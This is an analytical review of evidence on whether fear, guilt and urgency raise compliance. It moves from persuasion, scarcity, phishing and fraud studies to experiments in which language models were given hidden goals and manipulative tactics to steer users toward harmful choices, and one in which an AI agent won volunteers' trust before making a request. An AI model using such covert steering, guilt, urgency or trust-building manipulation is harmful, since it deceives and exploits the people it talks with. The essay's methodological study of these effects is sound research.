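Guilt can increase compliance. In a 1969 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross, people who believed they had given someone electric shocks were later more willing to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees, even though the campaign had nothing to do with the shocks. A 2016 meta-analysis by Franklin Boster and colleagues also found that guilt raised compliance on average. But people in experiments like Carlsmith and Gross's feel guilty because they think they have done harm, whereas a persuader usually has to create guilt with words alone.

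Messages have a smaller effect. In *When guilt works* (2023), Wei Peng and colleagues pooled 26 studies of guilt appeals with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of 0.19, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.28. An effect of that size would raise acceptance from 20 to 26 per cent. But the average covers seven kinds of outcome, including how guilty people felt, so it isn't an estimate of compliance. It also isn't corrected for publication bias, and 26 studies give correction methods much less data than the 158 comparisons for fear.

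Blunt guilt appeals can fail because they make people angry. In 1995, Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto showed working mothers advertisements for bread and dental floss, with guilt appeals of varying strength about how they looked after their families. The moderate appeals produced the most guilt, while the strongest produced anger and a worse opinion of the advertiser. Daniel O'Keefe's 2000 review of guilt research found that more explicit guilt appeals made people feel guiltier on average but persuaded them less.

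Reactance theory would predict this result, which counts against the claim that arousal makes people comply. Anger is a high-arousal state, yet the mothers who felt it were less receptive to the advertisements. Guilt may also increase compliance for reasons unrelated to arousal, because people who think they have done wrong want to make amends.

### Fear or facts

A fear appeal almost always contains information, so even the positive results do not show that fear bypasses thought. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote a study of breast cancer in which the more frightening message told women that many patients die of the disease, while the milder one told them that doctors can cure some cases if they find them early. Even a calm reader would have more reason to examine herself after the frightening version. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose the one that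 had received no message if they could, which makes the difference in information as large as possible.

A 1974 experiment on drug warnings, also in their collection, shows how much information can matter. Frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on the intentions of users (−0.17) or non-users (−0.05), but messages about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. Participants already had views about marijuana, whereas the message was all they knew about the fictional drug. Readers who were thinking sensibly would respond this way, and so would frightened ones. The result also shows that a false warning can be very persuasive when people have nothing to check it against.

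Gain-framed messages ("vaccination protects you") and loss-framed messages ("without vaccination you are unprotected") convey much the same information, so comparing them comes closer to holding the facts constant. In 2007 O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 93 such comparisons about preventing disease, with 21,656 participants. The gain-framed messages were slightly more persuasive, by r = 0.03, mainly because of studies about dental hygiene. Emphasizing harm therefore did not make messages more persuasive when the facts were similar, but this is only indirect evidence about fear, because messages about topics like flossing frighten few people.

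People's beliefs about the remedy also seem to matter more than how frightened they are. Moussaoui and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, predicted intentions better than fear did. Bigsby and Albarracín similarly found that fear appeals work better when they include a statement that the remedy is effective. Readers who had stopped thinking should have been less sensitive to whether the remedy worked.

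Some studies suggest that frightening messages make people think more. In one described by Limbu and Huhmann, warnings about going without a COVID-19 vaccine led people to think more carefully about the message, which predicted a stronger intention to get vaccinated. But in a study of the HPV vaccine, loss-framed messages lowered people's hope, and with it their thinking and their intentions. In both studies, people who thought more were more willing to be vaccinated.

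If fear stops people from scrutinizing a message, it should help weak arguments at least as much as strong ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of individual results includes eight pairs of samples that differ in argument strength. In seven of the pairs, fear helped more when the arguments were strong. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fear prevents scrutiny, because each sample had between 23 and 54 people, four of the seven differences were very small, and the one difference in the opposite direction was large.

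Researchers have seldom tested whether fear itself persuades people. They did not measure fear in 177 of the 248 samples. When they did, it was usually to check that the message was frightening, not to find out whether the people it frightened most were the ones it persuaded. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that disgust or anger might account for some of the effect, or that any strong arousal might work as well as fear.

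Most of these messages also gave honest advice. About four in five of the samples concerned health, and people who responded by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking usually had good reason to. Simpson distinguishes such warnings from messages that use fear to sell or discourage something without evidence, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Studies of honest warnings alone cannot show whether fear makes people better at recognizing good advice or more willing to accept any advice.

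## Urgent messages in sales, phishing and fraud

Shops, websites and fraudsters often tell people that time or stock is running out. Researchers know most about these messages in sales, where they can test different wordings without doing much harm. They know less about these messages in phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password, and least about them in frauds that take people's savings.

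### Limited time and limited stock

Shoppers can miss out on a product because the offer ends or the stock sells out, and it is easy to treat the two as the same. *Troubling Online Shopping Habits?*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly article about a survey of deceptive designs on shopping websites, describes countdown timers and limited-time offers as "urgency" designs that exploit a bias towards scarce things.

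Limited-supply and deadline messages give customers different information. If a bank's chatbot writes that only 50 accounts are left, the customer may infer that many other people have opened one, which is some evidence that the account is good. If it writes that the offer closes tonight, the customer learns nothing about other people's choices but has less time to compare accounts.

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) pooled 416 results from 131 studies. In the 193 results on purchase intentions, people who saw a sign of scarcity were on average 0.31 standard deviations more willing to buy than people who saw none (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.37). *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) pooled 335 results from 37 articles and found an average effect of 0.28 on a broader outcome that combined demand for a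 product with its desirability and perceived value. The table gives the effects by type of scarcity, with confidence intervals.

| Type of scarcity | Barton and colleagues | Ladeira and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limited time | 0.34 (0.16 to 0.53) | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.50) |
| Limited quantity, whatever the cause | not estimated | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| High demand | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) |
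| Restricted supply | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.51) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |

Both analyses found that deadlines make people more willing to buy. The abstract of the 2023 paper is easy to misread, because it lists kinds of scarcity that make a purchase more likely, "but not urgency". Ladeira and colleagues meant that limited time and limited quantity did not differ significantly.

High demand had a much larger effect than restricted supply in the 2023 analysis but a smaller one in the 2022 analysis, where the difference was not significant. The rankings may differ because the teams sorted the studies and combined the outcomes differently, so neither is a reliable guide to which message works best.

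An effect of 0.34 would raise acceptance of an offer from 20 to 32 per cent, by the conversion used earlier for fear appeals. Real customers may respond less, because 178 of the 193 results on purchase intentions came from hypothetical situations in which people spent no money. The other 15 results averaged a similar 0.35, but their interval ran from 0.10 to 0.61 and they covered every kind of scarcity. Publication bias seems less of a problem, since effects were about as large in dissertations (0.35) as in peer-reviewed articles (0.31).

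Commercial trials suggest a much smaller effect on actual sales. In 2017 Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones of Qubit, which sold software for personalizing websites, analysed 6,700 experiments in online shops. Messages about low stock raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9 per cent. Countdown timers and other deadlines raised it by 1.5 per cent.

Suppose 3 per cent of a shop's visitors normally buy something. If the extra 1.5 per cent of revenue came entirely from new buyers, a timer would raise that share to 3.045 per cent, or one more buyer for every 2,200 visitors. An effect of 0.34 would raise it to 5.4 per cent. The shop would need about 2.3 million visitors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller increase.

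The comparison is rough, because many website visitors never notice the timer or don't want to buy, whereas participants in an experiment usually have to read about the product. Still, Qubit had a commercial interest in showing that such changes worked, which makes its small figures more believable.

A deadline can also make people buy sooner without increasing the number who buy. Suppose 20 of every 100 customers would open a savings account this month, two of them tonight. If the message "closes tonight" leads eight of the other 18 to open theirs tonight, tonight's total rises from two to ten, while the month's total stays at 20. In a trial that ended at midnight, the message would appear to have made compliance five times as common.

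Neither meta-analysis tested whether scarcity works by arousing people, and Ladeira and colleagues report that researchers disagree about its effects. Robert Cialdini and others argue that scarcity arouses people and makes them less willing or able to think, while Brannon and Brock argue that it makes people decide more carefully.

One comparison by Barton and colleagues seems to favour the second view. Deadlines had an effect of 0.63 on products that matter a lot to the buyer and 0.20 on products people choose casually. If deadlines worked by catching people who weren't thinking, one would expect a larger effect on the casual choices. But the 0.63 comes from only nine results, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.06. Barton and colleagues also suggest that such deadlines often accompany a discount, which gives a careful customer a good reason to buy.

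Their analysis also found that deadlines had almost no effect for products people buy for practical reasons (0.02, from six results). A savings account is practical and matters a lot to most people, so these averages lead to nearly opposite predictions about the urgent savings message.

### How deadlines limit search

Sugden, Wang and Zizzo's *Take it or leave it* (2019) tests more directly how deadlines work. In the experiment, 209 people, mostly students, each did 30 shopping tasks. In every task, six price offers appeared one after another, and participants kept whatever they didn't spend of a ten-point budget. In half of the tasks, one of the first three offers expired after 4 or 12 seconds, while the other offers stayed open until the end.

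In one task, the expiring price was 1.75 points, the best earlier price was 2.27, and three cards were still face down. Each of those cards was equally likely to show any price from 0 to 10. A participant who let the offer expire could wait for all three and then pay the lowest price still open, which would on average be:

(10 / 4) × [1 − (1 − 0.227)⁴] = 1.61

Waiting would therefore save her 0.14 points on average. But there was a 56 per cent chance (0.825³) that none of the three cards would show a price below 1.75, in which case she would pay more than the price she had turned down, so someone who dislikes risk could sensibly take the offer.

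Sugden and his colleagues found that people with less time to decide accepted offers less often. When accepting and waiting were equally good on average, participants accepted about 55 per cent of the time if they had 4 seconds and 69 per cent if they had 12. The researchers had expected time pressure to increase acceptance, because people might fall back on whichever choice was certain.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 136 people and more time limits. Acceptance was 52 per cent at 4 seconds, 55 per cent at 8, 70 per cent at 12 and 61 per cent at 18. It was 32 per cent at 2 seconds, but many participants seem to have run out of time before they could click, which the computer counted as a refusal. Real deadlines can have the same effect, since a customer who is still deciding when an offer expires has in effect refused it.

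The shorter limit did not make people's choices obviously worse. In the first experiment, participants chose a higher price over a lower available one in 1.7 per cent of tasks, whether they had 4 seconds or 12 to decide. When they accepted an expiring offer under the longer limit, they usually did so within 4 seconds anyway.

Sugden and colleagues suggest that people with more time thought more about the uncertainty of waiting, and that this made the certain price more attractive. If so, more deliberation increased compliance. They call this explanation a conjecture because they came up with it after seeing the results.

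They conclude that such offers benefit sellers mainly by discouraging search, rather than by impairing reasoning. In a University of East Anglia announcement, Sugden described time-limited offers as a way to stop consumers from comparing an offer with others in the market. A bank could do this even to a calm, clear-headed customer. If its offer really closes tonight, she has to decide before other banks can send her their rates.

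The experiment used real time limits, so it does not show how people respond to claimed urgency. The researchers also did not measure how pressured participants felt. They point out that a salesperson at the door, unlike a row of cards on a screen, adds social pressure to answer quickly.

Sugden and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In Huck and Wallace's experiment, shoppers accepted expiring offers too readily, though many seem not to have realized that the same shop might offer a lower price later. In an experiment by Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, shoppers turned down too many good expiring offers. Those who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking complied less, turning down more of these offers.

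Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin let people who had accepted an offer punish whoever had made it. People tended to punish those who had set a deadline. Customers might likewise resent a bank that used a deadline to win them, but the bank could not detect this by counting new accounts.

### Deceptive website designs

"Dark patterns" are website designs that confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want or manipulate them into doing something. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested several of them on large samples of American adults. In a talk with the same title, Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out that the popularity of dark patterns suggests that they work but does not prove it.

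In their first experiment, the researchers told participants that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. When the website offered a plain choice, 11 per cent accepted the plan. Acceptance was 26 per cent with a mildly manipulative design and 42 per cent with an aggressive one that made people click through several extra screens to refuse. The aggressive design included countdown timers, but these made people wait before moving on instead of hurrying them.

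About 13 per cent of people who saw the aggressive design expressed anger, compared with 6 per cent of those given a plain choice. Another 11 per cent left the survey, and counting them as refusals lowers the acceptance rate from 42 to 37 per cent. The worse moods came entirely from people who refused the plan. Only those people had to go through all the extra screens, so anger didn't necessarily make them refuse.

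The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the designs separately. Some people were told that few memberships were left and that the offer would soon expire. Luguri and Strahilevitz report that these "must act now" messages did not make people more likely to buy, whereas hiding the price, obstructing refusal and asking confusing questions did. People were assigned to messages at random, so this is fairly direct evidence about claimed urgency, although the message combined a deadline with low stock.

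The study is weaker evidence about arousal because the researchers asked about mood, but not about how anxious or agitated people felt. People who saw the urgent message reported a better mood than those who saw the ordinary offer, perhaps because the urgent one began by congratulating them. The message may have failed to increase acceptance because it didn't alarm anyone, or because people were alarmed but still refused.

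One question used a confusing double negative, and 33.4 per cent of the people who saw it gave an answer that accepted the plan. Only half of those who gave that answer said afterwards that they had accepted. Recording only clicks would have counted many errors as agreement. Participants may also have thought the stakes were low, because acceptance did not differ significantly between a plan costing $8.99 a month and one costing $38.99, and Strahilevitz reports that about three-quarters of participants thought they would probably cancel after the free month.

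### Surveys of hurried shoppers

In livestream shopping, a host demonstrates products on video while viewers ask questions and buy. For *The Impact of Interpersonal Interaction on Purchase Intention in Livestreaming E-Commerce* (2024), Ling, Zheng and colleagues analysed 603 questionnaires from shoppers. The more time pressure shoppers felt, the more closely their intention to buy was related to their interaction with the host and other viewers.

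Ling and colleagues define time pressure as the sense of urgency that shoppers feel because of limited offers. The card experiment set a four-second limit, but these researchers didn't assign anyone to feel urgency. A woman who already wants a coat has more reason to worry that the sale will end than one who doesn't, so wanting the coat could explain both her sense of urgency and her intention to buy.

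An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the pressure. The third study in *Product presentation in the live-streaming context* (Zhang, 2023) had 118 participants and varied both time pressure and how well the seller presented a product. Better presentation increased participants' intention to buy by a larger amount when time pressure was high. Zhang argues that people in a hurry look for less information elsewhere, so they rely more on what the seller shows them.

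Such a result can occur even if pressure does not make people more willing to buy on average. Suppose calm shoppers rate their intention to buy at 4 out of 7 after a poor presentation and 5 after a good one, while hurried shoppers rate theirs at 3.5 and 5.5. The presentation matters twice as much to the hurried shoppers, but both groups average 4.5, because pressure lowers intention after a poor presentation as much as it raises it after a good one.

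### Which phishing emails people click

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails to find out who clicks. In 2018 Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson analysed nine such emails sent to about 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for urgency and for signs of authority, such as appearing to come from someone senior. They emphasized that signs of authority made people more likely to click.

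The study included 62,000 employees but only nine emails. The researchers rated existing emails rather than sending two versions that differed only in urgency. If the urgent emails also tended to come from senior people or concern pay, adding more employees would not show which feature made the difference.

The topic of a phishing email can greatly affect how many people click its link. In a 2025 study by Grant Ho and colleagues, more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health received simulated phishing emails over eight months. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked a link in an email about updating their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about the organization's holiday policy.

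That is a 17-fold difference, but it can't show whether urgency increased or reduced compliance. The study was designed to test anti-phishing training, and the two emails differed in much more than urgency. For example, employees may have been more interested in an email about their holidays than in one about their passwords.

How well an email is disguised affects clicking too. In a study reported in 2025, Andrew Rozema and James Davis sent simulated phishing emails to 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, also to test training. They graded the emails by how obvious the warning signs were and how well the story fitted the recipient's work. About 7 per cent of people clicked in the emails that were easy to detect, and 15 per cent in the hard ones. An employee who clicks because a message looks like part of her normal work may not be alarmed.

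A smaller study did more to separate persuasion techniques from email topics. In 2017 Daniela Oliveira and colleagues reported sending simulated phishing emails to 158 internet users every day for three weeks. The emails combined techniques such as scarcity and authority with topics such as health and money. Younger adults were most susceptible to scarcity, and older adults to reciprocation, the feeling that one should return a favour. But an email about a scarce opportunity may appeal to people without frightening them, so the result for younger adults is not clear evidence that alarm makes people more susceptible.

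Laboratory studies have tested actual time pressure more directly. In 2019, Helen Jones and colleagues asked 224 people to judge whether emails were legitimate, and those told to answer quickly made more mistakes. In 2022, Marcus Butavicius and colleagues varied both time pressure and the clues that could reveal a fraudulent email. They also found that time pressure made people worse at detecting phishing.

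As with headlines, people who make more mistakes are not necessarily complying more, since some of the mistakes may be rejections of genuine emails. The experimenters also set the deadlines, which were not part of the emails. An employee with 80 unread messages may be short of time whatever they contain, which could make her easier to deceive even with a calm message.

Urgent wording may protect some employees, because security training often teaches people to treat unexpected urgency as a warning sign. A trained employee who reads that her account will close within the hour may stop and check, whereas she might have clicked on a less urgent message without thinking.

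### What fraud victims can tell us

Fraud victims often recall that a caller rushed or frightened them, but their accounts can't show that panic made the fraud succeed. To find that out, researchers would also need to know how many people panicked and refused to pay.

Interviews with fraud victims alone can make panic seem to increase compliance even when people who panic are less likely to pay. Suppose that a fraudster calls 1,000 people and makes 900 of them panic. Of those 900, 36 pay (4 per cent), while six of the 100 who stay calm pay (6 per cent). A researcher who interviews only the 42 victims will find that 86 per cent of them panicked, and may conclude that panic was the main reason they paid.

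People who refuse seldom appear in the records, because they have lost nothing and many never report the call. A 2019 study by Marti DeLiema and colleagues included some of them by surveying 1,408 people who had reported scams to a consumer organization in the United States and Canada. Nearly half had not engaged with the scammer, and nearly a quarter had engaged and lost money. The study still missed people who refused and never reported the call.

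Comparing victims with people who refused would still not show whether fear made the victims pay. A man who believes that the police are about to arrest him will be frightened, but he may pay because of the fear or just because he believes the story. The same problem arose with emotional reactions to headlines.

Victims also describe their state of mind only after learning that they were deceived. By then, the warning signs look obvious, and victims can explain missing them by saying they panicked. Some may also misremember the shock of discovering the loss as part of the original call.

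Urgency in fraud may work in the same way as a time-limited offer, by stopping the victim from calling her bank or asking her son for advice, so its popularity among fraudsters doesn't show that it works by reducing thought. The victim could be thinking as hard as she can, but with only the fraudster's information. If so, a delay before the payment goes through could protect her even if it didn't calm her down.

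Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to be defrauded, so they use harmless substitutes. The experiment described earlier used misleading advertisements, and both pleasant and unpleasant arousal seemed to increase people's intention to buy. Researchers can also make a harmless request in the way a fraudster might.

### A week of messages from an AI

Some fraudsters spend weeks befriending a person before asking for money, so compliance may depend more on trust than on alarm. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied this trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. Both partners tried to build a platonic friendship, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

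The volunteers trusted the AI more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages, and several described it as attentive and a good listener. When the AI asked them to install the app, 46 per cent did, compared with 18 per cent when the human partner asked.

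Those percentages correspond to about ten and four of the 22 volunteers. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Each volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If no one complied with both, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and the p-value is 0.18.

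The human partners were also university recruits with six hours of training, not real scammers, and they chatted with the volunteers as part of their normal work. The researchers acknowledge that experienced criminals might have done better. The requests differed too. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful.

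The study also did not establish that trust caused the extra compliance, because the AI differed from the human partners in style as well as in how much the volunteers trusted it. The researchers could have tested this by having the same AI make the same request after a week of friendly conversation with some volunteers and a week of purely factual conversation with others.

The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas the target of a real fraud can stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to it. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

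Even so, the results show that an AI can get a fair amount of compliance without relying on alarm. Its conversations were friendly and supportive, and one volunteer called its company "almost addictive". The researchers did not vary urgency, so they could not tell whether a deadline on the seventh day would have persuaded more people to install the app or made some suspicious of the AI.

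## Randomized experiments with persuasive AI systems

A chatbot can tailor each message to what the user has just written, which makes it harder to study than a leaflet. Researchers usually randomize the instructions they give the model. For example, they might tell one version to frighten people and another to keep to the facts, and each version writes its own messages. If people who talk to the first version comply more, the instructions caused the difference.

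### More manipulative cues, similar behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their view of a proposed policy or their preference between two supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of about equal size.

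In the explicit-steering group, participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had given it a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to pursue that goal with particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit-steering group, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The control group instead read on-screen flip cards that also favoured one side.

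Everyone then gave a final opinion and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaigning charity. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a smaller bonus in the plan they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements but led participants to believe the choices would cost them real money.

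Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative cues, from its efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. To measure propensity in the policy studies, they used another language model to check every response for eight manipulative cues. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering, though these figures depend on how accurately it detects the cues. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means portraying other people as alien or bad.

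The table shows how the three groups compared on each outcome, with the countries combined.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing belief | Reversed a belief | Agreed to a first step (petition or adviser) | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chat groups above flip cards, similar to each other | Both chat groups above flip cards, similar to each other | Both chat groups above flip cards, similar to each other | No significant difference |
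| Finance | Explicit above non-explicit, both above flip cards | Both chat groups above flip cards, similar to each other | No significant difference | Both chat groups above flip cards, similar to each other |
| Health | Non-explicit below flip cards | Explicit above both other groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Explicit steering did not have a detectably larger effect than non-explicit steering on any of the six measures of action. It did better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at reversing preferences between supplements. But the researchers did not count cues in the finance and health studies, so they cannot say whether people who changed their minds in those studies had encountered more cues. The explicit version was also allowed to deceive people, and false claims could account for its advantage.

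The similar results in the policy studies are weaker evidence against manipulative cues than they may seem, because many people in the non-explicit group met a cue too. Suppose that each conversation contains five responses from the model and that cues occur independently of one another. The share of people who meet at least one cue is then:

non-explicit steering: 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37 per cent

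explicit steering: 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ = 84 per cent

If encountering a cue made five more people in every hundred sign the petition, the two groups would differ by only 0.47 × 5, or about 2.3 percentage points. A study could easily miss a gap that small with roughly 1,100 people in each group, assuming an even split between subjects. If a cue made 15 more people in every hundred sign, the gap would be about seven points, and the researchers would probably have found it. The policy studies are therefore evidence against a large effect of manipulative cues on petition signing, but they don't rule out a modest one.

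The petition was also a narrow measure of compliance. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, so the study could not detect whether alarm made anyone willing to sign one they still disagreed with. The request to sign also came from the experimenters after the chat had ended, when any alarm might have faded.

Beliefs and actions did not always change together. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely than others to make both kinds of commitment, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The flip cards also make it harder to compare topics. In the health studies, the cards looked like focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which makes the chatbot look less effective there. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less engaging on health than on the other topics.

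### Why fear went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs towards the model's goal and to act accordingly when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had maligned other people or made participants doubt the world around them.

The result for fear appears to contradict the popular claim that alarm makes people comply, but the researchers assigned people to versions of the model, not to fear appeals. The model used fear in some conversations and not in others. If a user kept objecting, it may have used fear because its earlier arguments had failed.

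For example, suppose that 50 of 100 users are receptive and 50 are resistant. Whatever the model writes, 60 per cent of the receptive users and 20 per cent of the resistant ones end up agreeing with it. The model uses fear on ten of the receptive users and 40 of the resistant ones. The agreement rates are then:

with fear: (10 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.20) / 50 = 28 per cent

without fear: (40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.20) / 50 = 52 per cent

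Fear seems to cut agreement almost in half, even though it had no effect on anyone. If fear had raised agreement by five points among both kinds of user, the rate with fear would still be only 33 per cent, and fear would still seem to reduce agreement. Longer conversations could add to the problem, since people who argue may also chat for longer, giving the model more opportunities to use every cue.

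Chance may also explain some of the correlations. Akbulut and colleagues were exploring possible patterns, so they did not correct for the number of tests. Testing all eight cues against four outcomes would produce 32 correlations, and one or two would probably look significant even if no cue had any effect. The researchers left out rare cues, so they probably tested fewer than 32. They also revised these results after finding that they had filtered the data wrongly, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

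These objections apply equally to the cues that were associated with more belief change. A user who already distrusts politicians may lead the model to malign them, and may also be easy to persuade.

### A hidden goal and a list of tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked more directly, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, whether psychological tactics help a model that already has a harmful goal. Their 233 participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each came with four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

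Participants were randomly assigned to one of three agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent's goal was to help the user. The manipulative agent's hidden goal was to steer the user to one particular harmful option. Its instructions assigned 100 points for doing so, 50 for steering the user to either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good option. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of 11 manipulative tactics from the psychological literature, including guilt, flattery and urgency.

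The researchers counted how often people moved to a harmful option, either from the good one or from a different harmful one. For purchases, the abstract gives rates of 62.3 per cent with the manipulative agent, 59.6 per cent with the strategy-enhanced agent and 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent, while the body of the paper gives 61.4, 59.6 and 28.3 per cent. The figures in the body are probably correct, because only they add up to 100 per cent with the paper's figures for people who made other choices. For emotional problems, the abstract and body both give 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent.

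The hidden goal therefore had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. The percentages with and without the list were nearly identical, but the comparison is imprecise because each manipulative agent took part in only 114 purchase decisions, by 38 people. Even if we treat the decisions as independent, the data are compatible with the list changing the rate of harmful shifts by anything from a decrease of about 15 percentage points to an increase of about 11.

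The experiment is also a poor test of alarm's effects, because the strategy-enhanced agent seldom tried to alarm participants. It used urgency in 3.0 per cent of its responses about purchases and 0.3 per cent of those about emotional problems. If each conversation contained ten agent responses, and urgent ones occurred independently, only about a quarter of shoppers would have seen an urgent message. Guilt was also uncommon, at 2.4 per cent for purchases and 5.1 per cent for emotional problems. The agent's most common tactic was associating the harmful option with pleasant feelings, which it did in 29.8 per cent of responses about purchases and 45.8 per cent of those about emotional problems.

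Sabour and colleagues report how often the strategy-enhanced agent used each tactic, but not how often the other manipulative agent did. A model trained on human writing can already flatter and distract people, so the list of tactics may have changed the agent's behaviour very little. The tactics may also have made its motives easier to notice. When discussing purchases, 28.9 per cent of people who met the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who met the other agent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

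Participants also knew that they were using the advice to give ratings for an imaginary shopper and would not have to buy anything. A customer with her own savings at stake might argue harder with the agent or feel more alarmed by it.

### Detected tactics and belief change

Researchers can also study tactics by identifying them in many conversations and checking whether people changed their minds more when a model had used them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. They randomized whether the model had a hidden goal and manipulative instructions, whether it received personal information about the user, and whether any hidden goal was harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0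 to 100 before and after the chat.

The researchers then gave each conversation nine scores, using prompts from four earlier systems for judging manipulation, deception or persuasiveness. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of people's belief change, none of them statistically significant. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the model was, which had a correlation of 0.137.

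These near-zero correlations come from more than 1,000 conversations, so they are fairly precise and rule out a strong relation between the scores and belief change. The scores could still miss a real effect if they identify tactics badly. Most of the scores also cover manipulation or honesty in general, so they provide little evidence about alarm in particular. Fear might make people agree more while another tactic makes them agree less, and a score that combines the two would show neither effect.

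Shen and colleagues mainly analysed the size of the change, whichever direction it took, so their measure treats persuasion and backlash alike. If a pushy message moved one user 20 points towards the model's goal and another 20 points away from it, both would count as changing by 20. When the researchers took direction into account, the correlation for the general rating of persuasiveness was 0.095.

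Belief change was partly predictable. When four language models predicted each person's final rating, the changes implied by their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. This suggests that the conversations contained clues that the tactic scores missed. But the models also had each person's first rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up and a lot of room to move down.

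The study did not measure behaviour, so it cannot show whether the tactics affect compliance. Like Sabour and colleagues, the researchers mainly used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. A current model might use the same tactics more skilfully.

### A vulnerability score that rose with urgency

The result most favourable to the popular claim comes from *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with neutral or manipulative responses from a language model. The manipulative responses used authority, emotional urgency (including fear, scarcity and time pressure), social proof (the suggestion that most people agree) or appeals to the common good.

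The design has several advantages. Every participant saw both neutral and manipulative responses, so differences between people could not have caused the effect. The neutral responses had similar content to the manipulative ones, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions and tested three levels of manipulation. On their index of "behavioural vulnerability", which runs from 0 to 1, neutral responses scored 0.22. Emotional urgency scored 0.53 on average, with 0.37 at the low level, 0.53 at medium and 0.69 at high.

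The index combines three things:

vulnerability = α₁C + α₂(1 − T) + α₃E

C stands for compliance, T for trust and E for emotional reactivity, and the three αs are weights. A user who becomes upset scores higher even if she refuses the request. She also scores higher if the message makes her trust the AI less, although distrust might well help her refuse. The table uses invented values and equal weights of one third to show how the index could rise from 0.22 to 0.53 without any increase in compliance.

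| Hypothetical response | Compliance | Trust | Emotional reactivity | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| To a neutral message | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| To an urgent message, with the same compliance | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| To an urgent message, with less compliance | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Asif and colleagues recorded whether people followed each of the AI's suggestions, and they report that manipulative framing significantly changed compliance. The truth may therefore be less extreme than these examples. But the paper doesn't give the compliance rate for each kind of message or the weights in the index, so readers can't tell how much of the increase in the index came from compliance. The compliance rates for the neutral and urgent responses would show how much urgency changed compliance.

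The scores for the other framings also make it doubtful that arousal was the main cause. Authority scored highest, at 0.58, although calm expert advice may not arouse strong emotion. Appeals to the common good scored 0.46, only slightly below emotional urgency. The researchers inferred emotions by running software on what participants wrote afterwards. Such software mainly detects whether a text is positive or negative, so it may not distinguish panic from calm disappointment.

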